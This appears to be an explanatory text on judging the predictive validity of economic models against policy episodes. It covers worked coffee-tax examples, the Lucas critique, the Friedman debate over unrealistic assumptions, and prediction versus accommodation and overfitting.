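# Testing economic models against real policy changes: what counts as predictive validity

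## Models, policy changes and what would have happened otherwise

An economic model is a set of equations that links outcomes to policies, other conditions and parameters, which are fixed numbers that measure things such as how strongly buyers respond to price. Governments, central banks and competition authorities use models to predict the effects of a tax, tariff, subsidy or merger before it happens. *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test* (Adão, Costinot and Donaldson, 2024) describes predicting the effects of policy changes and other shocks as the main reason for quantitative work in trade and many other fields. Trade economists have mostly used general equilibrium models, in which many markets are linked and all prices adjust together. According to *Quantitative Trade Models* (Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach, 2016), applied versions cover several countries or regions and many industries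 that buy from one another, and have dominated the study of trade liberalization since the 1980s.

When a government adopts the policy, economists can compare the model's prediction with what happened. A real policy change with observable consequences is called a policy episode. Testing a model against one is hard because the data never include the outcome that would have occurred without the policy.

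### A tax on coffee

In a simple model of one town's coffee trade, buyers want 1,000 − 200P cups a day when they pay P dollars a cup, and sellers offer 300S cups when they receive S dollars. The 1,000 stands for other conditions, such as incomes, while the 200 and the 300 are parameters. With no tax, P and S are the same, and the two quantities match at a price of $2 and sales of 600 cups. Economists usually express such responses as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. A one percent price rise from $2 cuts purchases by 4 cups out of 600, so the elasticity of demand is about −0.67.

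Now the town puts a tax of 50 cents on each cup. If sellers receive S dollars a cup, buyers pay S + 0.5, so the market settles where 1,000 − 200(S + 0.5) = 300S. Sellers get $1.80, buyers pay $2.30 and sales come to 540 cups. The model predicts that the tax will lower sales by 60 cups a day.

An analyst might instead ignore the behavior of buyers and sellers and fit a line to past prices and sales. If rising incomes had raised the 1,000 to 1,100 and then 1,200, the records would show 600 cups at $2.00, 660 at $2.20 and 720 at $2.40, all exactly on the line Q = 300P. The line will forecast well as long as only incomes change. If the 1,200 rises to 1,300, the market settles at $2.60 and 780 cups, which is also on the line. But at the after-tax price of $2.30, the line gives 690 cups, a rise of 90, when sales actually fall by 60. Only the buyers' side of the market had changed in the past, so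 the records show how sellers respond to price. Predicting the effect of the tax also requires knowing how buyers respond.

The two-equation version is a structural model, which economists build from the aims and constraints of people and firms and intend to stay valid when policy changes. The fitted line is a statistical relation. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, recalls the original, narrower sense of "structural", in which a relationship is structural if it stays the same under a given class of policies. A relationship can therefore be structural for some policies and not for others. The town's demand curve, for example, may well stay the same after a tax but shift after a health campaign against caffeine.

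### When does a policy maker need the structure?

Structural models are laborious and rest on many assumptions. In 1953 Jacob Marschak, a leading figure at the Cowles Commission, the research group that laid much of the foundation of modern econometrics, asked when analysts can do without them. Heckman (1999) clearly explains the answer in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*. If the town has had the same tax before, and the analyst can adjust for incomes and whatever else has changed since, nobody needs the demand and supply curves, and forecasting is a "table look-up exercise". If the town has tried the tax only at other rates, the analyst has to interpolate between past results or extrapolate beyond them. If nobody has ever tried the tax, there are no past results to look up, and Marschak's case for structural models applies.

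Even with the structure, the analyst must also link the new policy to something that varied in the past. For the coffee tax, the link is the assumption that buyers react to 30 extra cents of tax as they would to a 30-cent price rise from a bad harvest. Some policies have no such link. In Heckman's example, a government starts taxing at random in an economy that has never known that kind of uncertainty, and no econometric model can forecast the result from past data. Forecasts can also go beyond the range of past data. If past prices never went above $2.10, estimating demand at $2.30 requires a guess about the shape of the demand curve. Marschak dealt with this by assuming straight lines.

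Marschak also saw that many questions can be answered by estimating only part of a model's structure. For example, the demand curve is enough to find how a price set from outside the market affects consumers' welfare. Under what Heckman calls Marschak's Maxim, researchers should estimate only the combinations of parameters that their question requires. The maxim is useful in practice because estimates of full structural models have often varied widely with the assumed form of the equations.

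An analyst can sometimes predict the effect of a new wage subsidy without a formula for people's taste for leisure. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, start from a simple model in which people choose their hours of work given their wage and their income from assets. Suppose a government that has never subsidized wages plans to top them up by 20 percent. Someone on $10 an hour will then face the same choice as an unsubsidized person with the same assets who earns $12, so the analyst can predict the $10 worker's hours from the hours that such people work now. The method works only if the subsidy affects people just through their budgets and if tastes for work are unrelated to wages among people with the same assets. It also fails for the best paid, because there are no higher earners to compare them with.

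The effect of a grant for sending a child to school is harder to predict where school is already free, because no family has faced a different price. The model has to relate the grant to differences that families have faced. A family with other income y gets y + w if the child works for a wage w, and y + g if the child goes to school and earns the grant g. A family with income y + g and a child's wage of w − g, but no grant, faces the same two amounts. Past differences in income and children's wages can therefore be used in place of differences in the price of school, provided the model is right that families treat the grant like any other money.

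### The Lucas critique

Marschak's reasoning assumes that the estimated relations stay the same when policy changes. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that a large class of policies would change them. He was criticizing the large statistical models of national economies that governments used both to forecast the next few quarters and to compare policies over many years. Lucas granted that the forecasts were good, but forecasters got them by ignoring data from before 1947, re-estimating their equations often and shifting them whenever recent errors ran in one direction. These adjustments can keep forecasts accurate while the model's parameters drift, so a good short-term record is no evidence of how well the model will predict the effects of a new policy.

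The parameters can drift because equations for consumption or investment summarize decisions that depend on what people expect. A new policy changes what it is sensible to expect, so the equations change too, even if the old estimates were exactly right for the old policy.

Lucas's clearest case is an investment tax credit, a refund of part of the price of new equipment. In Lucas's figures, the cost of capital is 14 percent a year and equipment loses 15 percent of its value a year, so holding a $100 machine for one year costs $29. A 10 percent credit (a figure chosen only for illustration) cuts the machine's price to $90. If firms believe the credit is permanent, they expect the used machine to sell for less next year, $76.50 instead of $85, because any buyer could get a new one with the refund. The year's cost falls to $26.10, a saving of $2.90. If firms know that the credit will be gone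 next year, they expect the used machine to be worth the full $85, and the year's cost falls to $17.60. This saving of $11.40 is about four times as large and gives firms the intended incentive to buy now.

The standard method of the time, which Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had used, treated every investment tax credit as permanent. Lucas compared its forecast with the response of firms that know the credit comes and goes. Such firms also invest less while the credit is off, because it may return and lower the price of capital. If the credit stays off for five years on average and then on for one, investment responds about 4.5 times as strongly as the standard method forecasts. If the credit is almost always reversed the next year, the ratio is about 7. Lucas calculated these ratios for hypothetical firms that adjust fully within a year, not from data on an actual credit, and he expected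 somewhat smaller ratios with slower adjustment. They show that the same equation, with the same fit to past data, can be right about one tax change and wrong by several hundred percent about another of the same size.

Economists call this kind of fault misspecification, meaning that the model's mechanism differs from the real one in a way that alters its predictions. In Lucas's case, the model leaves out expectations. Adding them is the remedy, and it works best when policy follows rules that people know and understand. Lucas saw no reason to hope for accurate forecasts of one-off tax measures.

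Heckman judged the evidence that policy changes alter the parameters of large economic models to be mixed at best, though the supply shocks of the 1970s certainly did unsettle them. The critique seems to matter more when a policy change is large or long-lasting. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, discuss forecasts that assume a central bank can keep surprising the public. That assumption is tolerable for modest changes over short periods, but during a long or large intervention people would notice and change their behavior. Newer methods avoid the problem for many linear models, but only if researchers can measure how the economy responds to several distinct kinds of policy shock.

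### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose the town introduces its coffee tax and sales fall from 600 cups to 570. In the same year, incomes rise and lift the 1,000 in the demand equation to 1,050. Without the tax, the market would have settled at $2.10 and 630 cups, so the tax reduced sales by 60 cups, as the model predicted. Comparing sales before and after the tax would suggest a reduction of only 30 cups, half of what the model predicted.

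The 630 is a counterfactual, meaning an outcome that would have happened without the policy or under a different one. The policy effect is the outcome with the policy minus the counterfactual without it, here 570 − 630 = −60. Economists can't observe the 630, so they estimate it, perhaps from similar towns without the tax, or with an instrument, a source of variation in the policy that is unrelated to the other causes of the outcome. When they check a predicted policy effect, the "actual" effect they compare it with is therefore also an estimate, with its own errors.

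The example also shows that a model can predict a policy's effect correctly and still miss the level of the outcome. The model forecast sales of 540 and the town sold 570, although its predicted effect was exactly right. A worse model that put the effect at −30 and ignored incomes would have forecast exactly 570, because its two errors would have cancelled out.

### Measuring agreement

Predictive validity is how closely a model's predictions of a stated quantity agree with observations that were not used to build the model. The quantity must be stated first because a model can predict one quantity well and another badly. Four quantities are common targets.

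- **Direction:** whether the policy raises or lowers the outcome. The check is whether the predicted and actual effects have the same sign.
- **Size:** how large the effects are. With several industries or groups, the usual measure is the slope of the line that best fits actual effects against predicted ones. A slope of 1 means that an extra point of predicted effect goes with an extra point of actual effect.
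- **Ranking:** which industries or groups the policy affects most. The measure is the correlation between predicted and actual effects, which runs from −1 to 1. (A correlation of the ranks alone tests the order and ignores the spacing.)
- **Level:** the value of the outcome itself, such as total sales. The measure is the percentage error, the prediction minus the outcome, divided by the outcome. For the coffee forecast it is (540 − 570)/570, or about −5 percent.

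Percentage error also works for a single effect, and it detects errors that slope and correlation miss. Correlation can also miss errors that the slope reveals. Suppose a model predicts that a trade agreement will raise the exports of three industries by 10, 20 and 30 percent, and the actual effects are 20, 40 and 60 percent. Every prediction is half the outcome, but the correlation is 1, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged. Regressing the outcomes on the predictions gives a slope of 2, which reveals the error.

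The slope has a blind spot too. The table sets three sets of predictions against the same outcomes of 20, 40 and 60.

| Predictions | Signs right | Correlation | Slope | Percentage errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 2 | −50, −50, −50 |
| 40, 60, 80 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | +100, +50, +33 |
| 60, 40, 20 | 3 of 3 | −1 | −1 | +200, 0, −67 |

In the middle row, the slope and correlation are perfect, but every prediction is 20 points too high. Anyone who reports a slope should therefore also report the intercept, which should be zero but is −20 in that row. In the bottom row, the predicted average effect is exactly right, but the predicted order of the industries is completely reversed.

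Real models can get both the size and the ranking of effects wrong. Kehoe's *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (2003) found that three prominent models of the North American Free Trade Agreement drastically underestimated its effect on trade and also missed much of the pattern across sectors. Scaling up their predictions would have corrected only the underestimate.

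How much error is acceptable depends on what the prediction is for. In the first version of the coffee tax example, incomes were steady and the true effect was −60 cups. If a model predicts −30, the town treasurer, who wants to know the revenue, would expect 50 cents on 570 cups, or $285 a day, and collect $270. The treasurer can accept that error, which is under 6 percent. But a health officer who wants people to drink less coffee would expect only half the true effect, and might drop the tax because of it.

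## Whether a model should be judged by its predictions or its assumptions

In the coffee model, the town buys exactly two cups fewer for every extra cent on the price. No real town buys coffee this predictably, but the model can still give the treasurer a good revenue forecast. Economists have argued for seventy years about whether false assumptions like this one count against a model. Much of the argument goes back to *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), in which Milton Friedman argued that critics should judge a theory by its predictions rather than by whether its assumptions are realistic.

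### Friedman's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The purpose of a theory is to predict accurately, and the predictions that count are those about the class of phenomena that economists want the theory to explain.
2. No theory's assumptions are literally true, so the sensible question is whether they are close enough to the truth for the purpose in hand.
3. The only way to find out whether they are close enough is to see whether the predictions are accurate enough.

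If all three hold, checking whether the assumptions are realistic adds nothing. As Friedman put it, "the two supposedly independent tests thus reduce to one test."

Friedman's simplest example comes from physics. A body falling in a vacuum covers a distance of ½gt² in t seconds, where g is about 32 feet per second per second. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and nobody can tell from that figure alone whether it is close enough to zero to use the formula. The formula gives nearly the right time for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but it is far off for a feather. Friedman concluded that people call the vacuum assumption false for the feather because the formula fails there, and that it is backwards to say the formula fails because the assumption is false.

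Friedman's next example supposes that the leaves on a tree are placed as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, knew the physics of light and could move at once to any free position. This implies that leaves are denser on the south side of a tree, but less so on the northern slope of a hill, and both implications fit observation. Similarly, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had worked out the best angles from complicated formulas. Friedman thought that firms, too, behave under a wide range of circumstances as if they knew their costs and demand exactly and chose the output with the highest expected return. Some economists had asked business people how they set prices and learned that they do not make decisions this way. Friedman thought such surveys were about as useful for testing the theory as asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long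 is for testing theories of longevity.

### Do the premises hold?

Philosophers disagree about whether prediction is the whole purpose of a theory. In *The Philosophy of Economics*, an anthology that reprints Friedman's essay with several replies, Daniel Hausman (2007) explains that realists want science to find truths and explain events, while instrumentalists value theories only as tools for anticipating and controlling events. A government that wants to know what a tax will do can take the instrumentalist view for the moment. Friedman's premise is odd, though, because it is limited to one class of phenomena. Most instrumentalists would count every observable consequence of a theory, including what business people say in surveys. Friedman excluded those survey answers and gave no rule for deciding which phenomena belong to the class.

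Assumptions are never literally true, either because they leave things out or because they state something false. Friedman pointed out that a fully realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the color of each trader's eyes. Omitting eye color introduces no falsehood, but assuming that firms know their demand exactly does. Leaving things out lets a theory explain a lot with a little, but that is no reason to think false statements are an advantage too. Herbert Simon called unreal premises a necessary evil that scientists accept because they can only calculate so much. He proposed instead that conclusions will be roughly right if real conditions are close enough to the assumed ones.

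The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and Friedman's own examples fit that premise badly. He gave no data on billiard shots. He was confident because he thought a player who couldn't get the same results without the formulas would not be an expert. He also argued that firms that stray far from the most profitable course lose money and eventually close. These are claims about how experts and surviving firms come about, and people can examine them without first checking any predictions about shots or prices. Friedman did think the countless uses of the theory that had not contradicted it provided a larger body of evidence, though he admitted that this record was very hard to document.

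Suppose somebody builds a high wall on the south side of a full-grown tree in July. Friedman's hypothesis implies that the leaves will rearrange themselves at once. If leaves get where they are by growing, the pattern will change only as new leaves replace the old. Friedman expected the limits of his hypothesis to depend on things like the kind of tree and the soil, not on whether leaves can move. But anyone who wants to predict the effect of the wall needs to know that they can't.

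### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson attacked the logic of Friedman's argument at a 1962 symposium of the American Economic Association. He argued that a theory's consequences include its own assumptions, because every statement implies itself. So if the assumptions are false, some of the consequences are false too, and even if others are true, they don't support the rest. For example, "whales are fish" and "fish live in water" together imply that whales live in water. That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't make whales fish or give any reason to expect them to have gills.

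A defender of Friedman can reply that the words "as if" restrict his hypothesis to the density of leaves, so failing to find leaves that think is no evidence against it. Samuelson's logic also seems to rule out useful theories. Every theory in physics is false somewhere, yet engineers rely on these theories to design new bridges. An analyst who kept only the consequences that somebody had already checked could not give advice about a new tax.

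But this reply is incomplete, because economists who know that a theory is partly false need some reason to expect its next prediction to be true. Friedman answered that a theory's success with one class of phenomena raises confidence in it for another, by an amount that depends on how closely related the two seem. Judging how closely related they are requires some knowledge of how firms and buyers actually behave, which is what the assumptions describe.

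At the same symposium, Simon doubted that economists had checked even the predictions. He divided the theory of the firm into two claims about people, that they want the highest profit and that they can and do work out how to get it, and one about markets, that prices and quantities settle at the levels that maximize profits. Friedman's defense is that the market claim can be true even if the claims about people are false. Simon objected that nobody has observed whether it is true, since an economist is no better than the firm at finding the most profitable output. Friedman's best answer is that economists can test what follows from the claim, such as a higher price and lower sales after a tax, without knowing the most profitable output. But that answer doesn't support his argument about survival, because nobody can check that surviving firms are the ones that maximize profits.

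### Musgrave's three kinds of assumption

Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, traced the dispute over unrealistic assumptions to a failure to separate three uses of the word "assumption". A coffee model that ignores tea, for example, could be making an assumption in any of the three senses.

- **Negligibility assumption:** the price of tea has too little effect on coffee sales to matter. This can be true even in a town full of tea shops.
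- **Domain assumption:** the model applies only to towns without tea shops.
- **Heuristic assumption:** the analyst leaves tea out to make the first version simpler and means to put it in later.

Each use calls for a different check. A claim that tea has a negligible effect is close to what Friedman had in mind, because the analyst tests it by seeing how far the predictions go wrong when the model leaves tea out. With a domain assumption, the analyst can walk around the town and look for tea shops before predicting anything. If the analyst leaves tea out only for the time being, a bad prediction from the first version shows little, because the analyst already knew it was incomplete.

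These distinctions also undermine Friedman's claim that more significant theories generally have more unrealistic assumptions. If tea makes no difference, the assumption that it makes none is true. A domain assumption that is false of almost every town makes a theory less significant, because the theory applies almost nowhere.

Friedman could reply that people often discover a theory's domain through its failures. Nobody knew from the air pressure alone that the formula would work for a ball and not for a feather. He also said that a statement of where a theory works is part of the theory, and that experience will keep revising it. Both points are fair, but a town that learns its model's domain only through failures has to suffer them first, and they can be expensive when they involve a tax or a merger.

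### Hausman's used car

In his own reply, first published in 1992 and included in the anthology, Hausman accepts for the sake of argument that only narrow predictive success matters. Friedman would then reason that a good theory predicts well in its domain, so the only test of a theory is whether it does, and nothing else about it is relevant. Hausman compares this to arguing that a good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, so the only test is to drive it, and whatever a mechanic finds under the hood is irrelevant.

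Judging a model only by its past predictions is like buying a used car after a test drive without looking at the engine. The test drive covers only a small part of what the car will have to do, and the engine's condition tells the buyer something about the rest. Likewise, a model's assumptions offer some evidence about how well it will predict in situations where it hasn't been tested. Checking them would be unnecessary if every future prediction could be tested in advance. Checking them is most useful when a model has failed or will be applied to new conditions, as when a government uses it to evaluate a new policy. A later section examines how well models predict in new conditions.

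Hausman grants that some faults don't matter. A broken air conditioner doesn't matter in a car driven in Alaska, and assuming that buyers can divide grain into infinitely small amounts does no harm. He also accepts that the condition of a car's parts matters less when the car has run well for years. But economists rarely have such a record for their models, and econometric studies are harder to interpret than a test drive.

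Friedman could fairly reply that mechanics know which kinds of wear are dangerous because they have seen many cars break down, so their judgment also comes from past predictions. Hausman largely agrees, since he would test assumptions by how well the theory predicts in general, including phenomena that Friedman would call irrelevant. Friedman allowed that assumptions can provide indirect evidence about a theory. He is still right that examining assumptions badly is worse than useless, because what business people say about their pricing may be a poor guide to what they do. They still disagree about whether surveys and similar facts can ever count against a theory whose main predictions have so far been right.

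Friedman's later work suggests that a model's assumptions can matter even when its predictions have been accurate. In the 1960s many economists relied on the Phillips curve, a statistical relation in which unemployment is lower when inflation is higher. It had held up well, and policy makers hoped to reduce unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation. In a 1968 address, Friedman argued that this would not work for long. When the government creates more money, prices start to rise before workers expect it. Workers take jobs at wages that look good at the old prices, and unemployment falls. Once they notice that those wages buy less, they ask for more, and unemployment returns to its earlier level while the higher inflation remains. Friedman thought the initial effects might last two to five years. In the recession of 1973 to 1975, inflation and unemployment rose together.

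Picchio, in *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered*, points out that a defender of the Phillips curve could have answered Friedman with his own essay. The defender could have argued that the curve was predicting inflation and unemployment well, and that workers' beliefs about prices belong to a different class of phenomena, so an objection about those beliefs attacks the realism of an assumption. Picchio considers the reply that Friedman's hypothesis would have won on predictions alone once the curve had failed. That is true, but waiting for the failure would have meant saying nothing for several years while governments acted on the curve.

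Picchio notes that the historian James Forder disputes the usual story of what economists believed about the Phillips curve before 1968. If Forder is right, the episode is weaker evidence about how the profession came to change its mind. Either way, the warning that the curve would fail could be found in the assumption about workers but not in the past correlation, a point Lucas generalized a few years later. Examining the assumption told Friedman where to expect the failure, but the test was still whether his prediction held, and the 1970s showed that it did.

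### Models that make no definite prediction

Some of the best-known models in economics hardly predict anything, and economists value them anyway. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden 2000) examines two of them. In George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, owners know the quality of their cars and buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. The cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from zero upward, and any car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their car at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody buys. Cutting the price doesn't help, because owners of the better cars withdraw them, and at any price p the average car on offer is worth at most 3p/4 to a buyer.

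The other model is Thomas Schelling's, which anyone can run with coins on an 8-by-8 grid. Each coin represents a person who is content if, say, at least a third of their neighbors are of their own kind. Discontented people move to the nearest empty square where they would be content. Fairly mild preferences like these generally produce sharply segregated neighborhoods, as Sugden confirmed with a computer program.

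Taken literally, Akerlof's result is false, since people buy used cars every day. Akerlof gave no evidence that sellers know much more than buyers, and neither author stated a testable hypothesis. Sugden nevertheless thinks we can learn something true about the world from both models. He sees them as imaginary worlds from which readers reason by induction to the real one, much as someone who knows several cities might make a guess about another. The more credible the imaginary world is as an account of what could have been true, the more confidence the guess deserves. To be credible, the assumptions must fit together and fit what people know about real causes, as Sugden says in a passage quoted in the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*. Sugden therefore gives assumptions a role that Friedman denied them.

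Mäki (2009), in *MISSing the World*, treats theoretical models as isolations, which often single out one mechanism and use false assumptions to exclude everything else. The model then stands in for the real system, and the question is whether it resembles that system in the respects that matter for the modeler's purpose. On this view, a false assumption can work like a vacuum pump in an experiment. But experimenters know that they have pumped out the air, while modelers who invent a world from scratch may not know what they have left out. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, instead see modeling as inference from assumptions to conclusions, so they put more weight on whether a conclusion still holds when the assumptions change.

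A model of one mechanism can't forecast how many used cars people will sell, because other mechanisms also affect sales. It is therefore unclear how prediction can test the model. Akerlof mentioned that real markets use guarantees and brand names to get around the problem he modeled. But as Sugden recognizes, if markets that resemble the model count in its favor, and markets that don't resemble it count as evidence of such remedies, no observation can ever count against it.

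Suppose a state uses Akerlof's model of the used-car market to decide whether every seller must provide an independent inspection report. The model predicts that owners of good cars could then get a fair price, so more good cars would come onto the market. The state can check the direction of this effect, but it can't work out the size from the model alone. Estimating the size requires measuring how much more sellers know than buyers and how much existing guarantees already help. Credible assumptions are a good reason to take a mechanism seriously, but the state still needs to test a prediction to learn whether the mechanism is strong enough to justify a law.

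### Harmless for which prediction?

Near the end of his essay, Friedman applies the false assumption that cigarette companies are perfect competitors, firms too small to influence the price, to two policies. He expects it to give a broadly correct prediction of how a permanent rise in the federal cigarette tax would affect retail prices. It gives the wrong prediction for the Second World War, when the government put a ceiling on cigarette prices while costs were presumably rising. Perfect competitors would have cut their output, but the companies produced substantially more while mostly keeping to the ceiling, probably to protect their market shares and brands.

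Friedman added that people would doubtless have seen before the event that the assumption was unsuitable for price control. But no prediction had failed yet, so they would have needed to know something about the companies to see this.

For example, suppose that in a second coffee town, each extra 10 cents on the price cuts sales by about 18 percent, and the town buys 600 cups a day at $2. One analyst believes that many sellers compete and that a cup costs them $2 to make. In fact, a single company owns all the shops, and a cup costs it $1.50. With this demand, the company makes the most profit by charging 50 cents above its cost, whatever that cost is.

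| | Analyst's model: competition, cost $2.00 | Truth: one company, cost $1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Price today | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Price after a 50-cent tax | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Cups sold after the tax | 221 | 221 |
| Cups sold under a price cap of $1.80 | 0 | 895 |

The analyst's model predicts the effect of the tax exactly. Friedman observed that a price rise equal to the tax fits both competition and a monopoly that faces the right kind of demand. But the model wrongly predicts that the price cap would end coffee sales in the town, when sales would actually rise by almost half. The analyst could not find this error with any amount of data on past taxes, but could find it quickly by checking the company's bills for beans and wages.

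Friedman was right that a false assumption can be harmless for some problems and harmful for others, but wrong that only a model's own record of predictions can show which. The assumption that sellers compete is false in this town, and whether that matters depends on which policy the town is considering and which outcome it wants to predict.

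## When a prediction counts as out-of-sample

Friedman and his critics agreed that accurate predictions count in a model's favor. But a modeler who already has the facts can adjust a model until it fits them, which philosophers call accommodation. Prediction here means agreement with facts the modeler did not use. Economists call data out-of-sample if it played no part in building, fitting or choosing the model. A holdout is data economists set aside for a test.

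The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that shows why the difference seems to matter. A copier watches 99 flips of a coin, writes down the results and adds that the next flip will be heads. A predictor writes down all 100 results before the first flip, and the first 99 turn out right. The two lists are identical, but almost anyone would be more willing to bet on heads after seeing the predictor's list. Nobody guesses 99 flips by luck, so the predictor must know something about the coin, while the copier has only recorded flips that had already happened.

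### Overfitting

Suppose demand in the coffee town is still 1,000 − 200P, but the weather and other chance events add 10 cups on some days and take away 10 on others. An analyst has records for five days.

| Price | $1.80 | $1.90 | $2.00 | $2.10 | $2.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups sold | 650 | 610 | 610 | 570 | 570 |

The best straight line, 1,002 − 200P, misses every record by 8 or 12 cups. A curve that uses powers of the price up to the fourth passes through all five exactly. At $2.30, where true demand is 540 cups, the line predicts 542 and the curve predicts 850. The curve has enough parameters to fit the chance variation in the records as well as the demand, which is called overfitting. Anyone who judged by the five records alone would choose the curve, but testing it on a sixth would reveal the error.

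Hitchcock and Sober treat overfitting as the central issue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. They imagine Penny, who proposes a theory after seeing part of the data and then predicts the rest, and Annie, who sees all the data before proposing one. Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, but Annie's good fit is not. Even so, they suggest that Annie's method, accommodation, is bad only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

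One guard against overfitting is the Akaike score, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. If the chance variation in the coffee data is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cups, the fitted curve gains 2.4 points over the line for its better fit and loses 3 for its three extra parameters, so the line scores higher. Hitchcock and Sober conclude that when people can see both theories and compare their scores, it makes no further difference which theorist predicted the data and which fitted a theory to them afterward.

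The score has two limits that matter for policy. It accounts for the parameters of the final model but not for the models the analyst tried and dropped. It also estimates how well a model will predict new data from the same source, so it can't show whether a new policy will change that source, which was Lucas's worry.

### Use-novelty

The philosopher John Worrall proposed that a fact can support a theory if the theory implies it and the theorist did not use it to construct the theory, a criterion he called use-novelty. Early accounts of prediction instead required the fact to be unknown when the theorist proposed the theory. That rule would exclude Mercury's peculiar orbit, which astronomers knew about long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, but which scientists still count as strong evidence for the theory. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall again denies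 that the order in time matters. Under use-novelty, a tax reform from 1985 can test a model written in 2005, provided the reform had no influence on the model.

Worrall explains the criterion with free parameters, the numbers that a theory leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can work it out by shining sodium light through two slits and measuring the pattern of light and dark bands. Assuming light is a wave, the bands support that value for the wavelength, but they do not support the wave theory itself. A different experiment that uses the same value would test both the value and the theory.

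Likewise, an analyst who chose the 200 in the coffee town's demand curve to match last year's sales can't cite those sales as evidence that buyers behave as the model assumes. Sales after a tax could be evidence, because the analyst would have no number left to adjust to fit them.

### Severe tests

Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, argues that tests should be judged by their severity rather than by Worrall's criterion. A test of a hypothesis is severe if the hypothesis, were it false, would probably fail.

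Data that someone has already used can pass this standard. If a teacher averages a class's exam scores and gets 540, that conclusion comes entirely from the scores, yet nothing could support it better. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, investigators used an identification number on a piece of steel to find the man who had rented the van. The steel was strong evidence against him even though they had built their hypothesis from it. The nineteen callers who claimed responsibility in the first day also built their claims from known facts, but those facts gave the claims little support because anybody who had heard the news could have done the same.

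A test on fresh data can also be too easy. If a model predicts that next year's coffee sales will be within 30 percent of this year's, the data are new, but almost any model would pass. Analysts can check for this by running a benchmark, a simple rival forecast such as "no change", through the same test. If the benchmark passes too, the analyst learns very little about the model from the test.

### Does it matter how a model came about?

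In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the uninformed. Mill and, later, John Maynard Keynes held that support depends only on the content of the hypothesis, the data and the relation between them. Keynes thought prediction looks special because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and its extra support comes from those grounds.

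There is a strong argument for this view. Suppose two economists arrive at the same model of a tax, one before a reform and one after. Their models will make the same predictions about the next reform, so it is hard to see how one could be more reliable. Colin Howson added a counterexample to the idea that data used to form a hypothesis can never support it. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, finds that 30 percent are black, and infers that about 30 percent of all the tickets are black. The draws suggested the hypothesis and also support it well.

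But Howson's example works because everyone already accepts the model of random draws and only one number is missing. In economics the model itself is usually in doubt. Votsis's *Objectivity in Confirmation* quotes Worrall's complaint that any core idea can be built into a system with the right consequences. If fit to known facts were all that counted, the facts would never support one core idea over another.

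Keynes and Howson are right that the history of a model doesn't change how well it will predict, but the history helps readers judge how easily the model could have fitted the data if it were wrong. A reader who had the finished model, the reasons for each assumption and a list of every version the author tried could ignore when the model was built, but readers of economics papers almost never have such a list.

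Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that when a prediction comes first, whoever produces the data may bend them to match it. Data that existed before the model was built to fit them are less open to this suspicion. This is a real risk in policy episodes, because whoever estimates the actual effect of a tax chooses the comparison towns and years. A sensible precaution is to make those choices before looking at the model's prediction.

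### Four grades of test

In the first section, we fitted the line Q = 300P to years in which only incomes had changed. The table lists four tests of that line, from least to most demanding. The neighboring town is identical except for its tax of 50 cents a cup.

| Test | Line's prediction | Actual sales | What a pass helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records set aside at random from the same years | 660 | 660 | Overfitting |
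| A later year with higher incomes | 780 | 780 | A relation that held only in the early years |
| The neighboring town with the tax | 690 | 540 | A relation that holds only under the old policy |
| A forecast published before the town adopts the tax | 690 | 540 | A model adjusted to a known outcome |

The line passes the tests on the random holdout and the later year because both come from the same process as the original records, in which incomes change and buyers pay no tax. Any rule that summarizes this process will pass them, whether or not it describes how buyers behave.

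Predicting the behavior of a group under another policy is a harder test, but the group can differ in other ways too. If people in the neighboring town liked coffee more, a good model could fail and a bad one could pass. Randomized experiments, which a later section covers, largely remove this problem. The neighboring town's sales are also on record, so the analyst may have seen them before making the prediction.

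The published forecast comes last because nobody can fit a model to an outcome that doesn't exist yet. It can still succeed by luck, especially if it covers only one reform. The forecaster must also state the predicted effect of the tax separately from the predicted level of sales, because changes in income can also affect sales.

The ranking holds for policy changes of similar size. Hindsight can't influence a forecast published before a tax rises from 50 to 51 cents, but testing the model on a neighboring town with a new 50-cent tax would reveal far more about it.

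### How known outcomes leak in

Trade economists now know that prominent models underestimated the effect of the North American Free Trade Agreement on trade. Suppose one of them builds a new model, fits it only to data from before 1994 and then "predicts" the agreement's effects. If the model gives small effects, the economist will suspect a mistake and keep revising it, probably until it gives large ones. The later data therefore influence the choice of model even though they are not used to estimate it.

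Even without hindsight, a wrong model can pass a test by luck if the economist tries enough versions. Suppose 20 models are all wrong, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. If the economist publishes only the model that passed, readers will think the chance of a false pass was only 5 percent.

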